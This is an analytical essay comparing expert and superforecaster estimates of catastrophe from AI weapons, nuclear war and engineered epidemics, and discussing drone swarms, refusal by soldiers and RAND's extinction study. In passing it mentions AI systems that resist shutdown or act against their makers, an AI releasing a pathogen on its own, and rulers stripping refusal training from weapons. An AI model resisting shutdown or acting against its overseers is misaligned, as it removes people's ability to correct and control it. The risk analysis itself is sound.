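Refusal is most effective when the leader cannot proceed without the person who refuses. If five people must all agree to a launch and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 41 per cent. Refusal is much less effective when the leader can ask somebody else. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his roughly 500 men to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in Poland, and offered to excuse anyone who did not feel able to. About a dozen accepted at once. The historian Christopher Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 per cent eventually avoided taking part, but the others killed about 1,500 people that day.

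The shootings still strained the men who carried them out, which was one reason the SS turned to gas. A gas chamber needed fewer killers, and they did not have to look at each victim. Autonomous weapons could reduce both the number of killers and their contact with victims much further.

A drone massacre could go ahead even if some of the human pilots refused to take part. If a fifth of the 4,000 pilots needed to launch 400,000 drones in ten days refused, the other 3,200 could finish the job in twelve and a half days. But the leader would then face 800 armed and trained people who opposed him and knew his plans. Some might warn the victims, tell a foreign government or turn their drones on him. He has to consider this risk before he gives the order, and it grows with the number of people he needs.

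A ruler with fully autonomous drones would need only a few programmers and technicians, whom he could choose for their loyalty. Developers can train AI systems to refuse some orders, but a ruler who controls the software could have that training removed. He could also test the machines beforehand to make sure they would obey, which he could never do as reliably with an army.

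## Expert estimates of likelihood and scale

There is little historical evidence of how likely any of these catastrophes is, so researchers have asked for probabilities from experts and from "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in forecasting competitions, mostly on political and economic questions a year or two ahead. The answers differ enormously. For an AI catastrophe by 2030, they range from 0.01 per cent to more than 20 per cent, partly because the surveys used very different definitions of catastrophe.

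### AI used for weapons and cyberattacks

The highest estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). This is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, answered between September and November 2025. They considered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each estimated harm only in fields they knew. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the five years to late 2030.

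The category closest to AI weaponisation is "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers people who use AI to write malware, develop weapons or cause mass harm. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe in this category at 21.0 per cent if governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks. They gave 21.5 per cent for AI with "dangerous capabilities", a category that also includes accidents and systems that act against their makers' wishes. With practical and cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to 12 per cent. The categories overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some catastrophes twice.

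In this study, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya would roughly meet the financial threshold even if it killed nobody. The 21 per cent is therefore not the chance that AI weapons kill a million people, and the study gives no way to work out how much of it involves deaths.

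The figures are also averages, which a few very worried experts can pull up. If eight out of ten experts say 5 per cent and the other two say 85 per cent, the average is 21 per cent. Most other surveys report the median, the answer in the middle, which here would be 5 per cent.

Another reason for caution is that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation because the outcomes are probably correlated. But even with precautions, the experts gave no risk less than a 5 per cent chance. People who have to divide points among five boxes may put a few in every box, which would inflate the estimates for the rarest outcomes.

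### Nuclear war and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has run three relevant surveys. The oldest is a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts discussed their forecasts in teams. It ended a month before ChatGPT was released, so its AI forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The tournament is still useful for comparing AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens because it used the same threshold for each, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar, who helped write up the AI results, gives the superforecasters' medians for all three.

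*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, while a sample of the American public said 10 per cent. The experts put the chance of China invading Taiwan by 2030 at 25 per cent, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. Pimpale thinks easier detection of missile submarines could help a state that leads in AI defeat a second strike, but the median forecast was the same with easier detection as without it. That is some evidence against his view, although the question did not describe a state with a large lead in AI.

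In the third survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model, based on past cases and expert judgement, to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic.

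| Event | Threshold | Period | Probability | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable social harm | Five years to late 2030 | 21.5%; 12% with precautions | AI experts, 2025 |
| Catastrophe from AI used for weapons and cyberattacks | Same | Same | 21.0%; 12% with precautions | AI experts, 2025 |
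| AI catastrophe of any kind | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 2.13%; 12% | Superforecasters; AI experts, 2022 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Same | By 2100 | 4%; 8% | Superforecasters; nuclear experts, 2022 |
| Engineered pathogen | Same | By 2100 | 0.8%; 3% | Superforecasters; biorisk experts, 2022 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | At least 10 million deaths | Before 2045 | 1%; 5%; 10% | Superforecasters; nuclear experts; US public, 2024 |
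| Epidemic caused by people | Over 100,000 deaths | One year, 2028 | 0.3%; 1.5% with more capable AI | Biology and biosecurity experts, 2025 |
| Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | An epidemic | One year | 0.15%; 1.0% with more capable AI | A model using history and expert judgement |

The first two rows give averages, and the survey results in the other rows are medians. The figures for biorisk experts come from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation).

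None of the rows covers only the use of AI as a weapon. The tournament's AI question covered any disaster that AI causes, and many of the arguments Hadshar summarises are about systems that resist shutdown or use up resources people need. In the epidemic survey, "human-caused" could include a laboratory accident. Nobody seems to have published a separate forecast for drone swarms, although they are the main candidate for a new weapon of mass destruction.

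### From probabilities to deaths a year

Multiplying a survey's probability by its threshold gives the minimum number of expected deaths. For nuclear war, a 5 per cent chance over about twenty years is roughly 0.25 per cent a year, and

**0.25% × 10,000,000 = 25,000 expected deaths a year.**

The superforecasters' 1 per cent gives 5,000. For an epidemic with the more capable AI,

**1.5% × 100,000 = 1,500 expected deaths a year,**

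compared with 300 without it. The Delphi figures can't be converted this way, because a catastrophe in that study need not kill anyone, so the minimum is zero.

Most of the 17-fold gap between nuclear war and an AI-assisted epidemic comes from where the researchers set their thresholds, so it doesn't show that nuclear war is 17 times as dangerous. The calculation treats every nuclear war as killing exactly ten million people and every epidemic as killing exactly 100,000. But COVID-19 killed far more than 100,000 people, and a large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions.

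If, of every hundred epidemics above the threshold, 90 killed 200,000 people each, nine killed five million each and one killed 100 million, the average would be 1.63 million deaths. At 1.5 per cent a year, that comes to about 24,000 expected deaths a year, sixteen times the minimum and almost the same as the minimum for nuclear war. The worst epidemic would account for more than 60 per cent of the deaths, but the survey's estimate would still be 1.5 per cent if that epidemic had killed only 200,000.

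In the lone-attacker model, which includes the size of epidemics, AI could raise the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points and add 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The epidemic survey has a larger rise in probability, 1.2 points, but a minimum of only 1,200 added deaths. The assumption about size therefore matters more here than the disagreement about probability. It is also harder to check, since nobody has observed an epidemic of this kind.

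### Why killing everyone is so hard

Some people mean human extinction when they call AI a catastrophic danger. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND Corporation team tried to describe a way in which AI could kill everyone. They didn't ask for probabilities, because they doubted these were much use to governments. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarises it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American).

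They found no plausible way to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. People are too numerous and too widely scattered for the world's warheads to hit them all. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and even attacks on the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

Pathogens were harder to rule out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team thought several engineered pathogens together might kill nearly everyone they reached. But isolated communities would shut themselves off, and to kill everyone, somebody or something would have to find them. By then, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the electricity and other services that AI relies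 on would almost certainly have failed. The team also considered whether extremely powerful greenhouse gases could warm the planet enough to make it uninhabitable, and found that in principle they could.

RAND concluded that extinction was not plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and that even such an actor would face great obstacles. This finding is less reassuring about misuse than about accidents, because Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" consists of people who might seek extinction. The obstacles also protect the last survivors much better than the first million victims, since an attacker who wants a global catastrophe doesn't need to reach people on remote islands.

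The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI in control of the world would need no special weapon and could take as long as it liked. It argues that past genocides needed little technology once the killers controlled the population. This is a good point about a world that has already lost control to AI, but when people misuse AI, it matters mostly for governments that control their victims' territory.

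Forecasters rank the means of extinction differently from RAND. The tournament's superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 0.074 per cent chance of reducing humanity to under 5,000 people by 2100, and engineered pathogens a 0.01 per cent chance. The biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens 1 per cent, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure. RAND's physical arguments seem a better guide than either group's estimates to which weapon could cause extinction.

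### Experts, superforecasters and base rates

Forecasters can start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened before, and adjust it, but here they could not agree on one. Bridget Williams, who co-wrote the tournament's biology results, reports disputes over whether to count failed or suspected biological attacks and whether to count suspected laboratory leaks. The 1977 influenza pandemic killed around 700,000 people by one estimate, and many scientists suspect that the strain came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Forecasters who count it have one human-caused epidemic above the 100,000-death threshold since 1945, a rate of more than 1 per cent a year before AI could help anyone, while those who exclude it may have none.

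Without a shared starting point, the estimates depend heavily on who gives them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Readers of the announcement noted that 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more worried than those who left. The biological figures are especially unreliable because only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey.

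The superforecasters may have had the opposite bias. Nobody will know for decades who was right about 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Superforecasters were better at this, but only because they predicted other superforecasters better. Hadshar notes that many of them had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as one in a million, instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee commenting on the announcement expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view, but the tournament did not test this.

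Some of the estimates contradict each other. In 2022 superforecasters put the annual chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, at roughly 0.06 per cent up to 2050. In the later nuclear survey, superforecasters put the annual chance of one that kills at least ten million people at about 0.05 per cent. Every war that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one, so the larger war cannot be more likely. The two groups were not identical and answered at different times, but the world had not become noticeably safer in between. The difference is so small that it is probably noise.

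The biology answers have a similar problem. Biorisk experts expected fewer biological attacks that kill at least 100,000 people than superforecasters did, yet their estimate of the chance that engineered pathogens kill a tenth of humanity was almost four times the superforecasters' estimate. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to specific ways a disaster could happen. The experts might also have had other routes in mind, such as a release by an AI system acting on its own.

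### The record on AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given them 24.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely.

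The same mistake affects the epidemic survey. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their figures therefore put the yearly risk at 1.5 per cent instead of 0.3. However, the participants might have given a lower figure if they had known how soon a model would pass the test and how little o3 would help beginners in the Active Site trial. The survey is probably best read as evidence that experts expect AI to raise the risk several times over, though it is uncertain when.

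They also thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if the leading models had to be closed and hard to trick, and if major economies required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. These conditions do not hold in late 2026, since open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

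Forecasters can underrate AI progress without underrating the danger of AI weapons, which also depends on motives and defences. After the tournament, superforecasters said that human-level AI by 2070 would raise their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 from about 0.2 to 1 per cent, so faster progress would have narrowed their gap with the experts without closing it. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between forecasters' accuracy and their views on long-term risk, though a few years of results would be unlikely to reveal one.

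### Whether any ranking survives

These problems make any ranking of all three dangers unreliable. In 2022, superforecasters rated nuclear weapons the most likely cause of the death of a tenth of humanity, followed by AI and then engineered pathogens. The specialists in each field put AI first, at 12 per cent, followed by nuclear weapons and then engineered pathogens. Both estimates for pathogens predate the AI models that led experts to raise their estimates for epidemics. A pathogen made with an AI model's help could also count under both AI and engineered pathogens.

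Nuclear war and human-caused epidemics are easier to compare because each has a more recent survey. However, the epidemic survey uses a threshold of 100,000 deaths and the nuclear survey uses ten million, and the share of epidemics above the lower threshold that would also pass the higher one is unknown. On the experts' figures without the more capable AI, that share would have to be 83 per cent for an epidemic that kills ten million to be as likely as a nuclear war of the same size. This looks far too high, so nuclear war ranks as more likely on those figures. At the 1.5 per cent epidemic risk with the more capable AI, the share would only have to be one in six.

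Two of the six influenza and coronavirus pandemics since 1918 each killed more than ten million people. That rate of one in three is well above one in six, but natural pandemics are a biased sample because they include only strains that spread around the world. An attacker's pathogen might die out after a few hundred cases, or kill 100,000 people in one region without spreading further.

The superforecasters gave a lower estimate than the experts for nuclear war but similar answers on epidemics, so nuclear war's lead is even less secure on their figures. If AI does raise the yearly risk of an epidemic to 1.5 per cent, that danger would overtake nuclear war on the superforecasters' figures if more than about one in thirty epidemics above the threshold killed ten million people. On the experts' figures, the share would have to be above about one in six.
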